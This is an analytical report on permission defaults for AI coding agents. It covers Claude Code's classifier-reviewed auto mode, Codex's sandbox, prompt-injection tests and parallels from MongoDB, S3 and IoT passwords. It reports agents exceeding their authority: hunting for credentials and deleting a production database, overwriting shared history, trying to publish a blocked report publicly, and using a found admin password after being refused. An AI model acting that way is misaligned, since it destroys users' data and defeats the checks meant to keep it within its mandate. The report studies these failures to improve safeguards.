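Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which runs in a terminal or code editor. It began with a much stricter default than Deep Agents or OpenClaw. It asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. During 2026, Anthropic replaced most of those prompts with a second language model that reviews the agent's actions, and published an unusual amount of data to justify the change.

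### How the default changed

Developers who tired of the prompts could already avoid them by turning on a sandbox or by starting Claude Code with a flag called "dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but demanding, because each new ability needed its own configuration and any work that required the network broke the isolation. The flag took no effort and gave no protection. In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode as a compromise between the two.

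| Date in 2026 | How a Claude Code session started |
|---|---|
| Before March | Manual approval, with the sandbox and the bypass flag as options |
| March | Manual approval, with auto mode available as a preview |
| 14 August | Auto mode for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By 28 September | Auto mode as the general default in the newest version |

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the August switch began on schedule. Anthropic had exempted Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through a cloud provider, to give their administrators time to review the change (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An earlier version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the starting mode for both groups.

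That exemption has since ended. Anthropic's current *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions from version 2.1.283, and no longer limits this to particular plans. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described that version on 28 September. Administrators can still choose a different starting mode or turn auto mode off. In October, Anthropic also announced auto mode as the default in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, and said it would notify Enterprise customers before changing their default.

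Some of the evidence against the economic explanation is therefore out of date. When Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's products in May and June, the products asked for permission by default, which suggested that a vendor might accept friction without being forced to. Within a few months, Anthropic decided that the friction was too high.

### How automated review works

Suppose the developer with the date bug gives the job to Claude Code in auto mode. The agent can read files and edit project files without review, because reading changes nothing and the developer can undo an edit. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project go to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

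The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block, and Anthropic has instructed it to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second decision replaces the first. The agent receives the reason for a block and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

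The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents the agent's explanations from affecting its decisions and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching it directly. But the classifier sometimes can't determine whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up, such as the job number when the agent cancels job 123. A separate check scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

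Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before making it the default:

| Test set | Type of error | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

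With the second stage, the agent interrupts users far less often, but more than twice as many dangerous actions get through. Anthropic could have kept the stricter version and accepted more interruptions, so the classifier still gives up some safety to reduce friction.

The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from real sessions, but the sample is only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a project) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

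Anthropic's list of behavior to block includes searching for other credentials after a login error, which is close to what the agent did at PocketOS. Claude Code would have let the agent open the file containing the token, because reading needs no review. The classifier would then have examined the request to Railway and might well have blocked it. A token limited to managing web addresses would certainly have prevented the deletion.

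### Do people read approval prompts?

Anthropic begins its argument for the change with the fact that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex's automated reviewer, which approves about 99% of the requests it reviews even though software doesn't get tired.

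Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they pay attention to some questions. But a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without looking closely.

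The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

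The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals are enough to work out how often they agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring human approval as well would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so in this experiment an inattentive human added almost nothing to the classifier.

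Testers also did worse as they answered more prompts. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

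The 13.6% figure may be too low for developers working on their own projects. The testers had no database to lose and didn't know the code well enough to notice that a command was out of place. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, which would raise the figure. Closing the gap of 75 percentage points would take an implausibly large correction. The gap would probably be smaller with subtler commands, since the classifier missed more of the 52 real actions than of these obvious ones.

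A bigger limitation is that Anthropic compared auto mode only with the old default, in which testers had to approve one command after another. The experiment is a fair test of whether auto mode is safer than what most users had, but it doesn't show that auto mode is the best available default. Claude Code already offered a third design, which runs commands inside a sandbox without prompts and asks the user to approve only what goes beyond it. Anthropic recommends this setup to people who want fewer prompts without a classifier, but it published no results for it.

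### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

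Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or the work they were doing. The interviews with Anthropic customers in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) include one with an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work where mistakes are serious.

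The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 320 manual sessions and 830 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing the rate of serious harm among all sessions.

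Two outside organisations also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is encouraging, but the 7% figure makes the classifier look slightly better than it is because it includes attacks that Anthropic used to improve it.

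Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested resistance to prompt injection with 72 scenarios, repeating each ten times:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with automated review | Attacks that succeeded with checks bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's newest models at the time | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Auto mode contributed very little to Anthropic's strong result, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack with no permission checks at all, leaving the classifier almost nothing to catch. Codex's reviewer prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is therefore better evidence about the models than about either company's permission system. It also left out the browser protections that both companies supply, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by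 the time Anthropic published the results.

### Strict prompts and the bypass flag

Anthropic defends replacing the old default by arguing that strict prompts drive people to switch them off. It reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and nearly half had written a rule that let some commands run automatically. Many of those rules allowed any Python command, which is nearly the same as allowing everything because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

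Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. A "sizable minority" had allowed every command that began with "python". One configuration file always permitted a command that launched a second Codex agent with its checks off.

Many users kept using Claude Code but removed the restriction, an option missing from the simple model, in which users either put up with a restriction's friction or leave. A vendor that measured only lost customers would conclude that the strict default did little harm to its business, even though the default was protecting fewer people every month.

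Anthropic recommends bypassing the checks in an isolated container with nothing valuable inside, where doing so is reasonable. The 25% figure doesn't separate those sessions from ones on a developer's own laptop, so we can't use it to judge how much danger bypassing the checks caused.

The new default also does little for people who were already bypassing the checks. If they had saved that choice, Claude Code kept it and at most asked them once whether they wanted to change. Those who accept auto mode do gain protection, because it ignores very broad rules such as the one for Python. But the August change automatically moved only people who had never changed the default and were still seeing the prompts. Anthropic itself called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed those prompts carefully, though the tester study suggests that few people did.

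If strict prompts drove people to the bypass flag, as Anthropic argues, the share of sessions that start with checks bypassed should have fallen since August, particularly among new users. Anthropic can check this but hasn't published the figure.

Auto mode is also good for Anthropic's business, because the company sells access to its models and an agent that works through the night uses them far more than one waiting for approval. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Early adopters were probably heavier users already, so some of that difference would have existed without auto mode.

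This interest is a reason to look closely at which comparisons Anthropic chose to publish, especially since it left out the sandbox, but it doesn't make the data wrong. In Anthropic's favor, it stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's extra computing, and it uses auto mode as the default for its own staff, where it bears the losses itself. In one case, an agent at Anthropic that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it.

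Customers still bear about the same share of losses as before, even though Anthropic's software now decides which actions to allow. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode for production work, told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

### Codex's sandbox

OpenAI chose a different default for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access when it runs on a developer's computer and can change files only in the current workspace. The operating system enforces both limits. Requests to exceed them go to the user unless someone has turned on the automated reviewer. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) lists the same sandbox and approval defaults at the end of August, after Claude Code had changed its own.

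| | Claude Code's default | Codex's default |
|---|---|---|
| Edits inside the project | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shell commands | Most go to the classifier | Allowed inside the sandbox |
| Network requests | Go to the classifier | Blocked unless the user approves |
| Who decides on unusual actions | A model | The user |

The sandbox removes most prompts without relying on a model's judgment. In an example that Trębacz and colleagues drew from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 needed approval. This is one company's setup, but it shows that a restrictive default doesn't require a prompt for every command.

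At that rate, a task with 300 tool calls would still prompt the user about 22 times. After roughly 700 actions, the user would have seen 50 prompts, the point at which Anthropic's testers had almost stopped noticing dangerous commands. At PocketOS, a sandbox like Codex's would have required approval for network access before the nine-second deletion, but a busy developer might have given it.

OpenAI addresses those prompts with an automated reviewer in Codex. Of the 720 requests in the example, it approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer method after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. In artificial tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone too far, and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still misled it, and that it can't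 see what the agent does inside the sandbox.

A reviewer combined with a sandbox has an advantage over a reviewer alone. If Claude Code's classifier wrongly allows a command and no sandbox is on, the command can do anything the developer's account can. In Codex, a command run inside the sandbox stays within its limits even if an attacker has fully taken over the agent. But once the reviewer approves a request to act outside the sandbox, the sandbox no longer protects the user from that action.

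OpenAI seems to want both layers for its own use. It requires staff to keep Codex in a sandbox, turns on automated review, and allows network access only to expected destinations unless someone approves a new one. This setup limits what an agent can reach more than Claude Code's default does, but it is less strict than Codex's default about who approves exceptions.

A sandbox causes less friction if its limits match the work. When users see too many requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises adjusting the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve more. Users might add a second folder the agent regularly uses, or allow one specific test command instead of every Python command. Similarly, organisations can give Anthropic's classifier a list of the repositories, storage and domains they trust.

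The sandbox can now also be used for more than the shell. In January, tools that users added to Codex ran outside the sandbox. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) now includes an example of running an MCP server inside it, though the user still has to set this up.

### Permissions that fit the task

Another way to reduce friction is to work out which permissions a task needs before the agent starts. Companies usually give permissions to a role, such as everyone in finance, because writing a new list for each task an employee does would take too long. An agent receives its task as text, so software can read the request and grant only the permissions the task seems to need.

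Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. There were 15 possible permissions, and each had a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. An agent with all of them had a total exposure of

(4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31.

A task that required one high-risk and one low-risk permission would need only 4 of those 31 points, so a perfect system would remove 87% of the exposure. Across the tasks, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of it. When Noyan added a small language model that predicted the permissions for each task, the reduction rose to 84.4%.

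However, removing permissions that the agent needed also improves the score on this measure. In the 100 tasks that Noyan kept for testing, the model withheld at least one necessary permission 21% of the time. Noyan had decided beforehand that a rate above 10% would be too high for a company to enforce the model's decisions, so the model did not meet the standard. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks, but granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

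How harmful a 21% failure rate is depends on what the agent does next. If it stops, about one task in five fails. If it asks the user for the missing permission, the user may see about one prompt every five tasks, far fewer than from a coding agent that asks about every command. Noyan didn't test whether people would read such rare prompts more carefully.

Prompt injection is less of a problem here than for a reviewer that works during the task, because the system sets the permissions before the agent reads any web pages or email. But an attacker who can influence the task description can still get broad permissions. The invented company's tasks were also probably much tidier than real requests, which often change halfway through and would then need a new permissions decision.

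### Rules that users write

Users could also set their own rules in advance to avoid repeated prompts without leaving every decision to the vendor. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

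One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions automatically and left the rest for the person to decide. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve everything | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
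| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. It was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference from the second group was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some of the rule-writers after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

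The main reason is that people rarely used their rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without interfering with the task, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. They didn't know that in advance, and a rule covering all private data might well have interfered with other tasks.

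More specific rules could help. Yan suggests that software could detect when someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person and offer to make that approval a rule, while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give users time to cancel without requiring an answer.

The study also casts some doubt on the claim that people don't read prompts. Participants who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. The two studies differ in many ways. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, had no other work to do, and read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands. Human approval may therefore still be useful when prompts are rare and easy to understand.

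Users may not notice when controls fail to protect them. All three of Yan's groups reported a similarly high sense of control over the assistant, even though the people with their own rules let far more unrequested actions through. A vendor could therefore sell controls that reassure customers without making them safer, and the customers would have little reason to complain.

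## Databases, cloud storage and consumer devices: earlier defaults that were tightened

Companies have tightened permissive defaults before. The database MongoDB, Amazon's S3 file storage and consumer devices such as security cameras all had default settings that let strangers in, or made it easy for owners to let them in by mistake. Each change came years after people had pointed out the danger, and mostly did not apply to existing installations. Scans suggest that MongoDB's change helped. There seems to be no before-and-after evidence for S3 or consumer devices.

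### MongoDB and the ransom attacks

Early versions of MongoDB, a database that many web applications use, accepted connections from any computer that could reach them and didn't ask for a password. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) explains that open settings like these made it easy to experiment, since a developer could install the database on a laptop and try it straight away. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that the same settings let anyone read, overwrite or delete the data on a server connected to the internet.

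MongoDB's developers had repeated warnings that the database accepted connections from other machines by default. Nakano asked in a bug report whether it could accept only connections from its own machine by default. McCallum (2011), in *make mongod bind to localhost by default*, made that change for Fedora, a version of Linux, by adding one line to the settings file. Shtylman complained in *mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default* that MongoDB's own package for Debian, another version of Linux, lacked that line. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* dates this complaint to February 2012.

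According to MongoDB's release notes, its official Linux packages became local-only by default in version 2.6, released in 2014. Other downloads stayed open until version 3.6 in late 2017. The delay was a little over two years for people who used the official packages and almost six for everyone else. Softpedia's *Old Configuration Error Leaves 30,000 MongoDB Databases Exposed* dates the fix to April 2015, probably because MongoDB was still updating the older 2.4 series that month with the open default.

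According to ZDNet, attackers hit more than 28,000 MongoDB servers in the first two months of 2017. They deleted the data and demanded Bitcoin for its return, although some had kept no copy. The companies that ran the databases and the people whose records were in them bore the losses, while MongoDB's maker mainly suffered bad publicity. In 2015 it had attributed exposed databases to how users configured them, which was unfair to anyone who had kept the old default.

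The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) links the 3.6 default to these attacks, and the timing fits. But the attacks can't explain the 2014 change, which came before them. Uncertainty about the risk can't explain much of the delay either, because the bug reports described the risk accurately.

The new default required little extra work from users. In a notice to users, Spencer J said nothing changed for people who ran their application and database on one machine. Those who used several machines had to add a setting to allow remote connections, and would see a "connection refused" error until they did. MongoDB still didn't require a password. Ottenheimer quotes its chief technology officer as saying "we can't help you at that point" about users who turn on networking without a password.

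### What later scans found

Several scans have counted MongoDB servers that were open to the internet. SecurityWeek's *Thousands of MongoDB Databases Found Exposed on the Internet* reported the earliest of these, by students at Saarland University. Shodan published a count in July 2015 and followed it with *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* that December. In the most recent, *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, Morag (2026) of the security company Flare also looked for signs of attack.

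| Date | Open MongoDB servers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Nearly 40,000 | SecurityWeek |
| July 2015 | Nearly 30,000 | Shodan |
| December 2015 | At least 35,000 | Shodan |
| January 2017 | About 56,000, half of them held to ransom | Rapid7 |
| January 2026 | 3,100, nearly half of them wiped | Morag |

The safer packages made no visible difference at first. In December 2015, the most common version among the open servers was 3.0.7, which was released after the change. Shodan concluded that many people were overriding the default, or had upgraded and kept their old settings file. Both are plausible, but anyone who installed 3.0.7 without the official packages would still have got the open default.

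By 2026 the number of open servers was about 90% lower than in 2015, even though Morag found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible from the internet. We would expect such a drop if the 3.6 default worked, but it isn't proof. The scans used different methods, Rapid7's total may include some servers with passwords, and much else changed in those years, including ransom attacks that must have persuaded many owners to close their databases.

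Some of the remaining exposure comes from people who repackage the software. Morag found 763 container images that start MongoDB with connections open to every address and no password. Two of them had more than 15,000 downloads each. Docker's own MongoDB image also doesn't require a password unless the user sets one up, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by CNCFStack. OpenClaw's container images are likewise more open than its regular installation.

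*No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) examined 25 popular open-source programs that people administer through a web page or an API. Nine let strangers take control by default, four had done so in older versions, and another five were easy to misconfigure. A scan of the internet found 4,221 vulnerable installations, and more than half were still vulnerable four weeks later. When the researchers deliberately exposed 18 of the programs, attackers broke into seven, some within hours.

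Karl and colleagues concluded that programs with secure defaults were considerably less likely to be compromised. They compared different programs, so the result can't fully separate the effect of a default from the habits of each program's users. Still, some of the fixes only require a user to copy one password once. Jenkins, which builds and tests code automatically, began creating an administrator account with a random password during installation. Jupyter Notebook, a tool for running code in a browser, did much the same.

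### Amazon S3

S3, the storage service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, keeps files in containers called buckets. AWS (2022) says buckets "are and always have been private by default", but customers could make one public by mistake. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes how strangers then find it by guessing its name.

*Stratosphere* (2023) found sensitive data in 10.6% of the public buckets it examined at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. One, owned by a travel agency, exposed more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports. The travellers had no part in setting up the bucket, and AWS bore little of their loss.

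In 2018 AWS introduced Block Public Access, a setting that stops a bucket from becoming public. It was on by default for buckets customers created through the AWS website, but not for those created with scripts or other software. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway's undo period similarly covered deletions made through its website but not those made with scripts or other software.

AWS closed the gap more than four years later. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that the block would apply to every new bucket, however customers created it, and that AWS would also turn off access control lists, an older way of sharing files. The rollout began on 5 April 2023, and by 28 April AWS (2023) had confirmed that it covered every region. Existing buckets kept their settings.

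No single incident seems to have triggered the change. AWS's *Heads-Up* presents it as applying recommended practice automatically, after years of leaks. Here too, the change required little work from customers. According to Help Net Security's *Amazon S3 to apply security best practices for all new buckets*, most had nothing to do. Those who needed a public bucket could create one and then turn off the block, though some had to update their scripts.

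No study appears to have measured whether fewer buckets became public afterwards. The data in *Stratosphere* end around January 2021, so they show only how the milder measures performed. The share of AWS buckets with dangerous permissions dipped in 2017 and 2018, around the time AWS launched a service for detecting exposed data and published several articles on S3 security. It was rising again within a year, despite the new features of late 2018. The trend is uncertain because the researchers could read the permissions of only about a quarter of public AWS buckets, and less experienced customers were also moving to the cloud.

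Warnings to individual owners did little better. Strangers had left messages in thousands of buckets warning that anyone could write to the buckets, and 46% of the owners kept uploading files, apparently without noticing. Owners who got a message in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely as others to close or delete the bucket within a month of the scan. Those with older messages were less likely to do so, presumably because attentive owners had already acted.

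AWS could still measure the effect of the 2023 change, because it reached different regions on different days and mainly affected buckets created by software. If the default worked, the share of those buckets that became public should have fallen in each region as the change arrived, while the share for buckets created on the website should have changed little.

### Mirai and the password laws

In 2016, malware called Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers. It scanned the internet for devices that accepted remote logins and tried about 60 common combinations of username and password, many of them factory defaults. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) puts the peak at around 600,000 infected devices.

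The attackers used this botnet to flood other people's systems with traffic. In September 2016 it knocked the website Krebs on Security offline. In October it hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and for several hours many people couldn't reach services such as Twitter and Netflix.

Mirai is a clear case of an externality. An infected camera usually kept working, so its owner had little reason to replace it or to pay more for a safer one. The manufacturer saved a little money by giving every device the same password. Dyn had no contract with the owner or the manufacturer. Better information for buyers would have helped only if they cared about attacks on other people's websites.

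Some owners couldn't have changed the password that the Mirai malware used, because it belonged to a hidden account that the device's settings page didn't show. The Chinese manufacturer Xiongmai recalled some of its cameras, but most infected devices remained installed.

California and the UK eventually responded with laws:

| | California's SB-327 | The UK's product security regime |
|---|---|---|
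| In force | 1 January 2020 | 29 April 2024 |
| Scope | Devices that connect to the internet, directly or indirectly | Most connectable consumer products, but not most laptops |
| Passwords | Unique to each device, or the user must set up a new login before first use | Unique to each product or chosen by the user, and not easy to guess |
| Other duties | "Reasonable" security features that suit the device | A contact for reporting flaws, and a stated minimum period of security updates |
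| Enforcement | The attorney general and local government lawyers; no private lawsuits | The Office for Product Safety and Standards |
| Maximum penalty | None set in the law itself | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day |

California's law took effect a little over three years after the attack on Dyn, and the UK's took effect seven and a half years after it. The UK tried a voluntary code of practice in 2018 before making any of the rules compulsory. Neither law covers devices that people already owned when it took effect. New buyers have to read a password off a label or choose one, and manufacturers have to print a different label for each device.

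SB-327 is weaker than a ban on shared passwords. It requires reasonable security, and a unique password is one way to meet that requirement for devices that people can log in to from outside their home network. A manufacturer might try to comply by protecting the login page while leaving a hidden account with a shared password. The UK rule makes this harder because it also covers passwords in pre-installed software, and it prohibits passwords that count upwards from one device to the next.

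The UK's penalties are large enough to matter. For a company with worldwide revenue above £250 million, the maximum is 4% of that revenue. Regulators also don't have to wait for an attack or identify its victims, which is an advantage when the victims have no dealings with the manufacturer.

But a maximum fine is a poor guide to how often a regulator will impose one. There is no well-known case of California enforcing SB-327, and there is little public evidence of how the UK regulator has used its powers. The lack of visible enforcement could mean that manufacturers comply or that nobody checks.

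There also seems to be no reliable count of devices with shared passwords before and after either law. Researchers can't easily produce one by scanning the internet, because testing passwords means trying to log in to other people's systems. That is partly why Karl and colleagues left default passwords out of their study. Counting botnets wouldn't settle the question either, since later versions of Mirai also exploited software flaws. A regulator could do better by buying a few hundred devices each year and checking their passwords. If it had started before the law took effect, the results would have shown whether the law worked.

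### What carries over to agents

MongoDB's solution would work almost unchanged for MCP servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) estimates that 6.8% of the MCP projects it examined have an unauthenticated exposure problem, usually because servers listen on every network interface, accept requests from any website, or have authentication switched off. Current templates and frameworks make these the easiest choices, so the paper recommends allowing only local connections by default and requiring an explicit setting to turn authentication off. Padilla also compares MCP servers to older databases, citing early versions of Elasticsearch and Redis.

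All of these vendors and governments left existing installations unchanged, as GitHub did with its tokens and OpenClaw with its sessions. This avoids breaking systems that people rely on, but it makes delay more harmful, because every month of a permissive default adds installations that a later change won't reach. Delay is particularly harmful for agent software while its use is growing quickly, since a default changed now will cover far more of the eventual users than one changed in three years.

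The comparison is less useful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do once it has access. A tester can check whether two cameras have the same password without knowing what either is for, but would need to know an agent's task to judge whether it should be able to delete database records.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, show how much default permissions matter. They gave agents based on six small models a series of jobs in an invented online shop, using nine database systems. Some jobs were traps, such as a request to free up disk space or a customer note with a hidden instruction. The researchers compared each database's default account with a restricted one, which for nearly every system followed the vendor's advice on least privilege. SQLite has no user accounts, so the comparison covers only the other eight systems.

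The restricted account eliminated permanent loss of the shop's original records on Valkey and Kafka but made almost no difference on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. On those four, agents could no longer drop whole tables but could still delete individual records, and deletions specified in the hidden instruction accounted for between a third and just over half of the loss. Kaya and colleagues chose this measure of loss after seeing the data, and larger models might have followed the instruction less often.

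Blocking all deletions, whether by default or by law, wouldn't have been a good solution either, because one of the ordinary jobs was to delete particular records. A law that required vendors to follow their own advice on least privilege would still have allowed the harmful deletions.

A restricted account can also lead an agent to look for a broader one. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, the agent read an administrator's password that the researchers had left in a table, and used it. Most of these agents had first been refused. The PocketOS agent did something similar.

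Defaults for recovery depend less on the task. Cassandra, another of the nine systems, automatically saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. None of its 432 trials with the default account ended in permanent loss of protected records, although the researchers attempted recovery within seconds of each mistake. Snapshots take up storage and can't undo a leak. But a regulator could test for them by deleting a table and trying to restore it, which is about as easy as testing for a shared password.

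## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: secure defaults as a legal duty

The password laws banned one particular default. From December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) will require most software and connected hardware sold in the EU, including many agent frameworks, to have a "secure by default configuration". The Act doesn't define a secure default, however, and its examples are products such as baby monitors and smart door locks. Manufacturers and regulators will have to work out what the phrase means for a program that people install to act for them.

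### What the Act requires

The Act applies to hardware and software that can connect, even indirectly, to another device or a network. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning the company or person that markets the product under its own name. The Act covers only products supplied commercially, but these can include software a company gives away to make money from something else.

Besides a secure default, Annex I requires manufacturers to protect the product from unauthorised access, give attackers few ways in and limit the damage an incident can do. They may not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and users must be able to reset it to its original state. Annex I doesn't name least privilege, although applying it would help manufacturers meet several of these requirements.

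The requirements apply "where applicable" and based on a risk assessment, which the manufacturer carries out itself. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that the assessment must cover the product's intended purpose and its foreseeable use, meaning what people are likely to do with it even if the instructions say otherwise. Authorities can demand to see the assessment. Some products, such as firewalls, also need an outside check, but coding agents aren't on the Act's lists of higher-risk products, so their makers can certify compliance themselves.

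A business customer can agree to a less secure default, but only for a tailor-made product and under explicit contract terms. Software built for one customer's closed network could qualify. The European Commission says a standard platform would not qualify if it has only minor changes for each buyer or if customers adapt it with plugins. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the duty by selling its ordinary coding agent under an enterprise contract.

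| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that carry out outside checks |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including the secure default |

These dates had not changed by September 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability must now send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. These reporting duties cover products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

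It is unclear whether the reporting duty would cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Nobody attacked the agent, so there was no exploited vulnerability. An agent's own mistake might count as a severe incident, but under the Act such an incident must affect the product's security, and Cursor was arguably working as designed. If authorities decide that such mistakes don't count, the reports they receive will leave out one of the main ways broad permissions cause harm.

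The maximum fine for breaching the Annex I requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. That may not change a large vendor's decision. In the simple model, a vendor whose restriction drives away 5% of users loses 5% of its revenue every year, which is twice the maximum fine. The vendor could reduce this loss by restricting only its European version. Authorities can also order a manufacturer to withdraw a product, and the threat of losing the whole EU market is probably more persuasive than the fine.

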